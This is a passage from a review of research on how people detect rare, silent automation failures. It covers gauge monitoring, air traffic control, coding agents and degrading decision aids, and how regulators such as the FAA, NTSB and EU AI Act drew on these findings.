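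A longer good run before the first failure might also make that failure more harmful, as Wickens and Xu's account implies. Sanchez's data on checking tend to support this, but Reichenbach and colleagues' data do not. Among their students with no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. That difference of three students could easily be chance.

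Warnings help less than Wickens and Xu's emphasis on instructions would suggest. The students in the life-support experiment knew that the aid was imperfect and had been told explicitly to check it, but they still showed a first-failure effect. The pilots in the 2000 study had more useful information because they had a sense of how often the predictor went wrong. That may be why the first bad prediction didn't catch them out, although pilots and students differ in many other ways too.

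Finally, experience with one kind of failure can leave people unprepared for another. In Sanchez's experiment, the eleventh and last error was always of the opposite kind to the first ten. People who had learned to distrust alarms met a deer with no alarm, and people who had learned to trust alarms met a false one. Only 17 of the 140 participants (12 percent) caught this error, compared with 54 percent for the other errors.

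## 2021 to 2026: Single failures in nearly perfect automation

Most researchers who studied first failures between 1999 and 2014 let the automation fail several times so that they could compare the first failure with later ones. Since 2021, two research groups have returned to automation that fails only once or twice in a session, which is closer to the equipment that pilots and controllers supervise. They also tested many more people than the twelve per group tested in 1996, so their estimates of detection rates are more precise.

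### One miss and one false alarm

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people supervise several automated displays at once. The displays were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable, so even the most reliable was wrong one time in twenty.

The group's next experiment used automation that was much closer to perfect. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023, published online in 2021) had 73 people monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation's only errors in that time were one missed target and one false alarm.

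About 25 participants (34 percent) caught the miss and about 49 (67 percent) caught the false alarm, so at least 24 recognized the false alarm but not the miss. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, however the two groups overlapped. But there was only one miss and one false alarm, so an unusually faint target or an unusually obvious false alarm could account for part of the gap.

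A miss is harder to catch than a false alarm because nothing draws attention to it. A false alarm directs the person to a particular object, and they only have to look at it and judge whether the automation is right. To catch a miss, they have to be looking at the right feed at the right time and find the target unaided. Someone who looks only when the automation reports something could catch every false alarm but would have almost no chance of catching a miss. Failures on the engine gauges of the 1990s were hard to catch for the same reason, since the red light stayed dark.

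Trust rose among participants who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did. This is reasonable, since those who missed the failures saw automation that seemed to work perfectly.

People who miss the first failure may therefore watch less closely afterwards, which would make a first-failure effect even harder to find. In the experiment, 34 percent of people caught the first failure. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of them would catch a second, while the others, reassured, would catch it only 25 percent of the time. Overall detection of the second failure would be 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.25, or about 34 percent again. An experimenter who compared only the averages could overlook the changes in both groups, although lower trust does not always lead to more checking.

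Foroughi and colleagues also tracked eye movements. People who detected the failures looked at the centre feed for longer at a time and moved their gaze to it more often. Those who detected the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes centred on it. Half of that period came after the false alarm began, and people who have just noticed an automation error will probably look around more, so some of this difference may be a result of detection instead of a cause.

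All 73 people had the automation, so the 34 percent is a detection rate, not a single-failure deficit. Nobody knows how many would have found the same target without automation after the same length of time.

### Changing expectations without changing the automation

At the University of Western Australia, Vanessa Bowden, Shayne Loft and co-workers have run a series of single-failure experiments in simulated air traffic control. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation. Aircraft cross a map of a sector, usually about eight at a time. Participants accept each aircraft as it arrives and hand it off as it leaves. They also look for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. To prevent a conflict, they select both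 aircraft, which makes one of them climb. If they do nothing, an alarm sounds once the two are too close.

In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023; online 2021), the automation detected and resolved every conflict but one. The experimenters varied only what participants expected. Instructions led some participants to expect constant reliability and others to expect variable reliability, and the failure came when participants expected reliability to be either high or low.

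Participants detected the failure better when they expected low reliability. In the 1993 gauge experiments, people learned whether reliability was constant or variable over two hours of use. Here the instructions alone changed detection, so people can watch automation more closely without first seeing it fail.

This result also suggests why the warnings in the 2010 life-support experiment did not prevent a first-failure effect. People have a reason to check at a particular time if they expect low reliability then, but a general warning does not give them one. An ideal supervisor would also check more when expecting low reliability, so the difference between the groups is not evidence of complacency in the critics' sense.

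People who expected high reliability trusted the automation more, but instructions did not fix the level of trust for the whole session. Trust rose with time on the task until the failure, so uninterrupted success evidently increased it too.

Automation reduced participants' workload, but they did no better on the tasks that remained manual, and they reported feeling less engaged. This counts somewhat against the idea that people neglect automation because manual tasks draw their attention away from it. If participants had shifted their spare attention to the manual tasks of accepting and handing off aircraft, they should have performed better on them, unless their performance was already near its ceiling. Some of that attention may have gone to unrelated thoughts, as mind-wandering accounts of vigilance predict.

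In 2023, Bowden, Long and Loft studied a different remedy, giving supervisors optional tools for checking the automation. When failures are silent, people use such tools only if they already suspect a problem or have a habit of checking, and those most likely to miss a failure are probably the least likely to do either.

### Highlighting conflicts or resolving them

Automation that resolves a conflict itself has what human-factors researchers call a higher degree of automation than a tool that only helps a controller find the conflict. In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and co-workers found that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves but people cope worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

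Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested lower and higher degrees of automation separately and together on 192 people. The lower degree highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts, while the higher degree resolved them automatically. Each participant experienced one automation failure.

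The reported miss rates are differences from the group that had only automatic resolution. If they are simple differences in percentage points, they also limit the possible miss rate in each group, because every rate must be between 0 and 100 percent.

| Automation | What failed | Miss rate compared with resolution only | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution only | Resolution | (baseline) | 8 to 58% |
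| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 points lower | 0 to 50% |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points higher | 23 to 73% |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher | 50 to 100% |

When the highlighting still worked, participants detected the failed resolution 23.6 seconds faster than people who had no highlighting. The conflict stayed marked on the screen, so participants could see that the automation had not acted on it. When the highlighting failed as well, a pair of converging aircraft looked like any other traffic. Bowden and colleagues concluded that participants had relied too much on the highlighting to decide where to look.

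With about 48 people in each group, an 8-point difference is about four people and a 15-point difference is about seven. Neither would be significant under Fisher's exact test at any of the possible baselines, though a more sensitive analysis might support them. The 42-point difference is about twenty people and would be clearly significant. At least half of the people who had only highlighting missed the conflict that was not highlighted.

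This large difference is the reverse of the lumberjack effect, because the group with less automation did worse. Griffiths and colleagues tested similar highlighting and automatic resolution in the same laboratory and got the expected result. Their 204 students completed three half-hour scenarios in which the automation mishandled six of 30 conflicts, a reliability of 80 percent. Those with highlighting resolved the conflicts the automation missed faster than those with automatic resolution.

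One experiment measured speed and the other found a difference mainly in misses, so the two results need not conflict. But the number of failures may also matter. People who encounter six failures can learn that an unmarked pair may still be dangerous, while people who encounter only one have to realize it during that failure. If this explains the different results, a designer who tested the two aids with frequent failures could choose the one that does worse when failures are rare. Neither experiment varied the number of failures, so neither tested this directly.

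Researchers need repeated failures to follow changes within one person. Students in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. They resolved fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when they were more tired or more heavily loaded than usual. They resolved more when their trust was higher than usual, although the same laboratory had earlier found that rising trust slowed people down. Trust seems to be an unreliable guide to how well someone is supervising.

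Liu (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, compared augmented-reality displays with 48 people in a driving simulator whose automation failed to detect hazards and gave no warning. Perceptual cues improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while displays of the car's planned actions increased their trust more. The air traffic results suggest that such cues would have to be very reliable, because drivers may stop looking where no cue appears.

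### Reliability that declines without warning

Automation can also get gradually worse. For instance, a factory's scratch detector might go from judging nine items in ten correctly to eight in ten. A supervisor has to notice that errors have become more frequent, because no single error would reveal the change.

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from an experiment that three of them had published shortly before. Sixty people each completed twelve scenarios in which they inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. A training phase, usually of 60 trials, taught them how reliable the aid was, either 75 or 90 percent. In the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked individual judgments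 and pressed a "Failure" button when they first concluded that the aid had got worse.

Tan and colleagues' statistical model implies that the following shares of typical participants had pressed the button by the end of the 100 trials.

| Starting reliability | No decline | 5-point decline | 10-point decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues summarized the results as thresholds, the size of decline that half of the participants would have reported. After 100 trials, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75 percent and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90. After 20 trials, the thresholds were 18 and 16 points. The 20-trial figures are extrapolations, since no participant experienced a decline of more than 10 points, but they show that people rarely reported a decline that early.

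Better automation therefore seems to make people more reluctant to report a decline, but people who started with the better aid were also better at telling a real decline from a run of bad luck. In the first column of the table, 31 percent of participants with the less reliable aid reported a decline that had not happened. The sensitivity measure d′, which takes false reports into account, is about 1.0 for a 5-point decline from 75 percent and about 1.5 for the same decline from 90 percent.

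Simple statistics explain much of this. In 100 trials, an aid that is 75 percent reliable makes 25 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so five extra errors are barely more than ordinary variation. An aid that is 90 percent reliable makes ten errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so five extra errors are easier to notice. This explanation fits the earlier analysis of the same data, which found that people with the more reliable aid reported failures later but more accurately.

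Individuals differed too much for a single threshold to describe them all well. According to the model, someone one standard deviation below average in their inclination to report would detect a decline from 90 to 85 percent about 16 percent of the time, while someone one standard deviation above average would detect it about 89 percent of the time.

Nearly half of typical participants would not have reported a decline from 90 to 85 percent after 100 trials, even though they knew a decline was possible and had a button for reporting it. A supervisor who is not looking for a decline would presumably need more evidence.

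### Silent defects in an agent's code

Programmers now supervise AI agents that write code for them, and an error that passes the tests is another kind of silent failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. Each round contained one correct solution, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The experimenters had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

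Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 percent). Sixteen people resolved only one of their two defects, and the totals imply that twelve of them resolved the second and four the first. The evidence for improvement is suggestive but not strong (exact paired test, p ≈ 0.08).

This looks somewhat like a first-failure effect, and feedback may have contributed to it. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions between the rounds, whereas someone who overlooked a failed gauge never found out. But the participants had also had more practice by then, and many had already met a visible defect before the first silent one, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effects of first and later failures.

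A visible failure seems to have improved attention only briefly, if at all. Participants resolved about 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible one in a round and 40 percent of those that came after it. They resolved 12 of the 24 that came immediately after it, but one of the 11 that came later, with a correct task in between. These counts add up to 13 of 35, or 37 percent, so the published figures differ by one resolved task. If that task belongs in the second group, making it two of 11, the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

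In 34 of the 43 cases in which participants failed to resolve a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code rather than checking it.

### Comparing the new miss rates with 1996

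No direct replication of the 1996 gauge experiment seems to have been published. The later studies use other tasks, and only some are similar enough for a rough comparison.

| Study | What people had to notice | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996, with two other tasks | One malfunction on a gauge | 58% |
| Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996, gauges only | One malfunction on a gauge | 88% |
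| Foroughi and colleagues, 2023 | One missed target | 34% |
| Foroughi and colleagues, 2023 | One false alarm | 67% |
| Bowden and colleagues, 2025, highlighting only | One unmarked conflict | At most 50% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, 2026, first round | One silent defect in code | 28% |

The miss rates in the newer studies are mostly higher than in 1996, but finding a target in a search feed or an error in a program takes more work than seeing that a pointer has moved. The 2023 session was also ten minutes longer, and the 58 percent from 1996 has a wide margin of error. The higher rates therefore do not show that people have become worse supervisors or that the 1996 study understated the problem.

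The time allowed for a response also matters. In the air traffic simulation, highlighting gave an advantage of 23.6 seconds, more than twice the 10 seconds that a gauge malfunction lasted. Slow responders who counted as successes in the simulation would all have counted as misses at the gauges. The programmers had minutes, since they moved on only when they were satisfied with their code, so their low detection rate is hard to attribute to a lack of time.

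Suitable software for a replication exists. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes a version of NASA's task set in which automation can run any task at a reliability the experimenter sets. NASA's original could automate only tracking and fuel management.

A replication would need more people and a full-length manual group, which the original lacked. If the true detection rates were 83 percent by hand and 58 percent under automation, it would need about 50 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The 2025 air traffic experiment had groups of about that size.

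## 1997 to 2026: What designers and regulators took from the experiments

Based on their 1996 study, Molloy and Parasuraman suggested that operators should train on automation that develops faults. A person who has only seen the automation work has little reason to keep checking it, and a fault during training gives them a reason without putting anyone at risk.

Later experiments give the suggestion some support. In the 2010 life-support simulation, students who had already met a wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept a later one, but a red alarm had shown them when something was still broken. A trainee gets no such sign after a silent failure, so an instructor would have to point out every miss. The instructor would also have to vary the faults, because few people in Sanchez's farm-vehicle simulation caught an error of the opposite kind to those they had met before.

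### Handing the gauges back

The laboratory also tested a remedy that designers could build into equipment. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) reported an experiment in which people took back the engine gauges from automation for ten minutes, in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, and then returned them. The design matches the laboratory's 1993 follow-up with 18 participants, so the article is probably the full account of that study.

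As in the 1993 version, people detected significantly more failures after a period of working the gauges manually than a control group that kept the automation throughout. This was true whether everyone in a group took over the gauges or only those whose monitoring had been below a set standard.

The comparison between the two ways of choosing who takes over provides weaker evidence. In the 1993 version, the average detection rate was so far below the standard that few people can have met it, so both groups probably received nearly the same treatment.

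The US Navy paid for this research because it wanted automation that could switch itself on and off according to what the pilot needed. Morrison's 1993 collection, which includes the earlier version, sets out thirteen provisional guidelines for such systems. According to one, the system should even out the difficulty of the pilot's tasks so that the pilot interacts equally with all of them. In the experiments, by contrast, participants used the joystick constantly and almost never had to touch a key for the engine gauges.

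The detection rates leave out the extra malfunctions that get through during a manual spell. If people monitoring by hand miss a quarter of malfunctions, close to the laboratory's 1993 figure, they let through four of the 16 that occur in ten minutes. Automation that is 87.5 percent reliable would have missed two, and a supervisor who catches 30 percent of its failures would have let 1.4 through, so the manual spell lets through 2.6 more. If people afterwards catch 60 percent of the automation's failures instead of 30 percent, as they did in 1993, they catch 0.6 more malfunctions every ten minutes and need about 43 minutes to make up the difference.

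With automation that is 99.9 percent reliable, the same calculation gives nearly 140 hours, because the more alert supervisor has so few failures to catch. Even these figures are optimistic, since they assume that the improvement lasts, and in 1993 it shrank over the following blocks. A designer who wants the benefit would do better to schedule manual spells when a missed malfunction does little harm, or to move them into a simulator.

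The manual period may also have worked only because it showed people many malfunctions and led them to expect more. If so, it would help a real pilot much less, because a pilot could take over the engine instruments for ten minutes and see nothing go wrong.

A review published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators recognize failures and recover from them. It also described the research on recognizing failures as limited and found few guidelines for designers.

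### Over-reliance as misuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley, of the Honeywell Technology Center, placed the findings in a wider theory. In *Humans and automation*, they defined "misuse" as relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. They called the opposite mistake, neglecting automation that would help, "disuse". They used "abuse" to mean designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who will work with it.

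In "Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley attributed poor monitoring to workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how conspicuously it displays its state. Their explanation closely follows the gauge experiments.

The detection scores cannot support the term "misuse," because it names a cause. Moray and Inagaki raised the same objection to "complacency," since a miss alone does not show its cause. Parasuraman and Riley's category of "abuse" partly makes up for this. They observed that when designers automate whatever they can, the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. On that view, whoever assigned a person to watch an almost perfect machine for hours shares responsibility for the miss.

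Their treatment of disuse explains why designers cannot eliminate silent failures just by adjusting a warning system's sensitivity. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of dangerous situations and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of safe ones, and that one situation in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous and produce 99 alarms, while the 99,900 safe ones produce 999. Only about 9 percent of the alarms are real. Making the system more sensitive to catch the last dangerous case will produce still more false alarms, and people will start to ignore the warnings.

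### The FAA's rules for designers

The clearest documented influence is in *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard. The chapter names a source for each rule. It cites Parasuraman and Riley for the rule that users should learn in training not to rely too much on automation, and the 1993 gauge experiments for the claim that over-reliance leads to missed failures. The standard thus includes the finding about repeated failures, but the reference list does not include the 1996 single-failure paper.

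Some of the rules fit their evidence poorly. The FAA recommends that nobody do "purely monitoring tasks" for more than 20 minutes at a time, citing the 1993 experiments and a review of vigilance research. The constant-reliability group did fall behind at about that point, but those participants were also flying by hand, and the people who only monitored did well throughout. The FAA's own explanation of the rule refers to users with other tasks. The vigilance research is a better basis for limiting pure monitoring than the gauge experiments, which better support limiting a monitor's other tasks.

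The FAA also recommends intermittent manual control during long periods of automation. In support, it cites the 1993 experiments, which did not test this, and the Navy guidelines. The reference list does not include the 1996 article that did test it.

These rules all use "should". The FAA uses "shall" for firmer requirements, including one, based on other sources, that designers make automation failures "unambiguously obvious to the user". A system that met this requirement could not fail in the way that students missed in 1996. That automation had not detected the malfunction, so it could not announce it. To meet the rule, a designer needs something independent of the automation to detect the failure.

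The FAA also advises that automation which runs for a long time without incident should give some sign that it is still monitoring. The green "OK" light in the gauge task was such a sign. But an indicator that confirms only that the system is running can make a supervisor more confident during the events the system has missed.

The FAA also warns that early training about automation bias may reduce the errors new users make by following wrong advice, but is less likely to help with failures they do not notice. A single silent failure is of the second kind.

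In its rule on critical functions, the FAA estimates that a person who watches only a critical function can respond to a malfunction within about a second, while a person busy with another task takes several seconds, during which the system may fail. It concludes that critical functions need constant attention, so automating them does not free the user to do something else.

### Accident investigators and automated cars

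By the time the single-failure paper appeared, Molloy was working at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. This link through one person does not show that investigators used the paper. The NTSB had reached a similar view ten years before the experiment, when its 1986 report on the China Airlines accident stated that people monitor poorly.

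The agency now applies that view to cars. Level 2 cars can steer and control their speed on some roads, but the driver remains responsible for watching. In comments on a proposed rule for automated trucks and buses, the NTSB drew on its investigations of Level 2 crashes and wrote of the "absolute necessity of developing an effective countermeasure" to automation complacency. It found the same problem in safety drivers, who sit in experimental self-driving cars to take over if something goes wrong. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, complacency can lead them to become distracted and stop monitoring the road and the system.

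The meaning of "complacency" has changed. The Catholic University group used the word for the poorer detection itself, while the NTSB uses it for a state that causes people to stop monitoring. The NTSB's meaning is closer to the pilots' self-satisfaction in the 1976 incident coding manual. An investigator who finds that a driver was looking at a phone can show that the driver was not monitoring, but has to infer the state that caused the lapse.

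In March 2026, after partly automated SUVs had struck stationary vehicles at highway speeds in San Antonio and Philadelphia, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described people as "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks" (Shepardson, 2026). She wanted the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to set minimum performance standards for safety technology.

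The agency does not oppose automation in cars. In a statement the same day, the NTSB's chair praised forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and cited an insurance-industry study in which rear-end crashes fell by 50 percent in vehicles that had both. With these systems, the person drives and the machine monitors for the rare event, which reverses the roles in the gauge experiments. A machine can monitor without fatigue, and a driver who is steering has to look at the road anyway. The monitoring research gives designers good reason to prefer this arrangement where possible.

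The NTSB cannot require it, because it has no enforcement powers. According to Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech* (2020), Tesla and NHTSA had both ignored its recommendations in the past. NHTSA promised to review the NTSB's findings carefully, but noted that states hold drivers responsible for operating their vehicles. If drivers are as bad at supervising as the NTSB believes, they are legally responsible for a task they do poorly.

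### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

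That term comes from automation research, but the Act cites no experiments, so its use of the term is not evidence that the drafters relied on the single-failure study or other work from the Catholic University laboratory.

The experiments are relevant to whether Article 14 can work. Knowing about a general risk was not enough for the life-support students or for the programmers who supervised a coding agent. Instructions helped more in the Western Australian air traffic simulation, where they led people to expect low reliability at particular times. A provider that wants its overseers to detect anomalies would therefore do better to tell them when the system is likely to fail than to remind them that it might.

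Article 14 sets no detection rate, so a provider could meet its wording with an overseer who is able to catch an error but seldom does. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, it requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This guards against false matches but not against matches the system fails to make. False matches are probably easier to catch than misses, as false alarms were in the near-perfect automation experiment by Foroughi and colleagues. If each of two reviewers independently caught 67 percent of false matches, the detection rate for the false alarm in that experiment, together they would stop 89 percent of them.

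These requirements do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards, the Danish standards body, explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Those standards are meant to turn the legal wording into working procedures, so they are the most likely place for a figure on how long someone may monitor or how many errors they must catch.

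### Skraaning and Jamieson's objection

Both the gauge experiments and the rules that followed them assume that an automation failure is easy to define. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, whose earlier work with Bagheri had questioned the evidence for complacency, think this assumption has misled the field. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers have defined the term too narrowly or too broadly, which limits what their models of human performance can explain. They support this with three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow definition.

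Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, summarizes their alternative. In an elementary failure, the automation breaks down or does not do its job. In a systemic failure, it works as designed but receives bad data from another part of the system. They also recognize breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, but exclude human and organizational slips from the classification.

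The malfunction that students missed in 1996 was a simple failure, visible to anyone who looked at the gauge. In both of the accidents that worried the early researchers, by contrast, the autopilot was working as designed.

This objection affects only how far the result generalizes. The single-failure experiments measure whether people notice a failure when the evidence is plain. In a systemic failure, a supervisor may notice a problem at once and still not understand it. Cooke attributes the Boeing 737 MAX accident that Skraaning and Jamieson discuss to a failed sensor and to Boeing's failure to draw attention to the new automation. Pilots who do not know what a system does cannot check whether it is working properly, however often they look. A 58 percent detection rate for a moving pointer is therefore of very little use in predicting how they would do.

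The article drew fifteen commentaries, which disagreed about what to do next. *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, by Cooke, proposed going further and measuring how the whole system reorganizes after a disturbance, for example by recording who talks to whom. Cooke reasoned that most automation works among many people and machines, and a single failure can spread through all of them. *Framing Automation and Human Error*, by van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), offered a complementary classification. It describes Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme as sorting errors by the visible symptoms of design problems so that instructors can write better training scenarios. Such scenarios would help supply the varied faults needed for the kind of training Molloy and Parasuraman proposed.

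*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes displays instead. It argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface shows what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. The gauge task fits this argument well, because a red light that came on whenever a malfunction went uncorrected would have made the failure hard to miss. But the designer would still have needed an independent way to detect the malfunction.

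Erin Chiou, also at Arizona State, doubted that the field needs a classification to make progress. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) warned that labels affect who gets blamed. After an accident, "automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" to the operator's training, while the organization that knew people monitor poorly may escape attention under either label. Chiou still thought the classification could give people who test equipment a shared list of problems, provided that a problem can have more than one label.

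Other replies concerned the lumberjack effect, the trade-off between routine performance and coping with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning had reported in 2020 that they did not find it among professionally qualified operators in realistic simulations. One critic replied that the study's method was too weak to support this conclusion. Another recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour the absence of an effect. That advice would suit research on first failures, where studies have often had too few participants to show whether an effect was absent or just undetected.

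Cooke also described an experiment in which teams noticed a teammate's failures but had trouble working around them. Demir and co-workers (2021) had teams of three photograph targets with a simulated drone. One member was a confederate of the experimenters who played an artificial intelligence and sometimes failed, for instance by misunderstanding a request. At other times the display lost information about the drone's location. Teams worked around the faulty display by sharing the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, they could only keep repeating the request, and many moved on without the photograph. Some participants decided that the mistake must be their own, because they were new to the task and expected the AI to know better.
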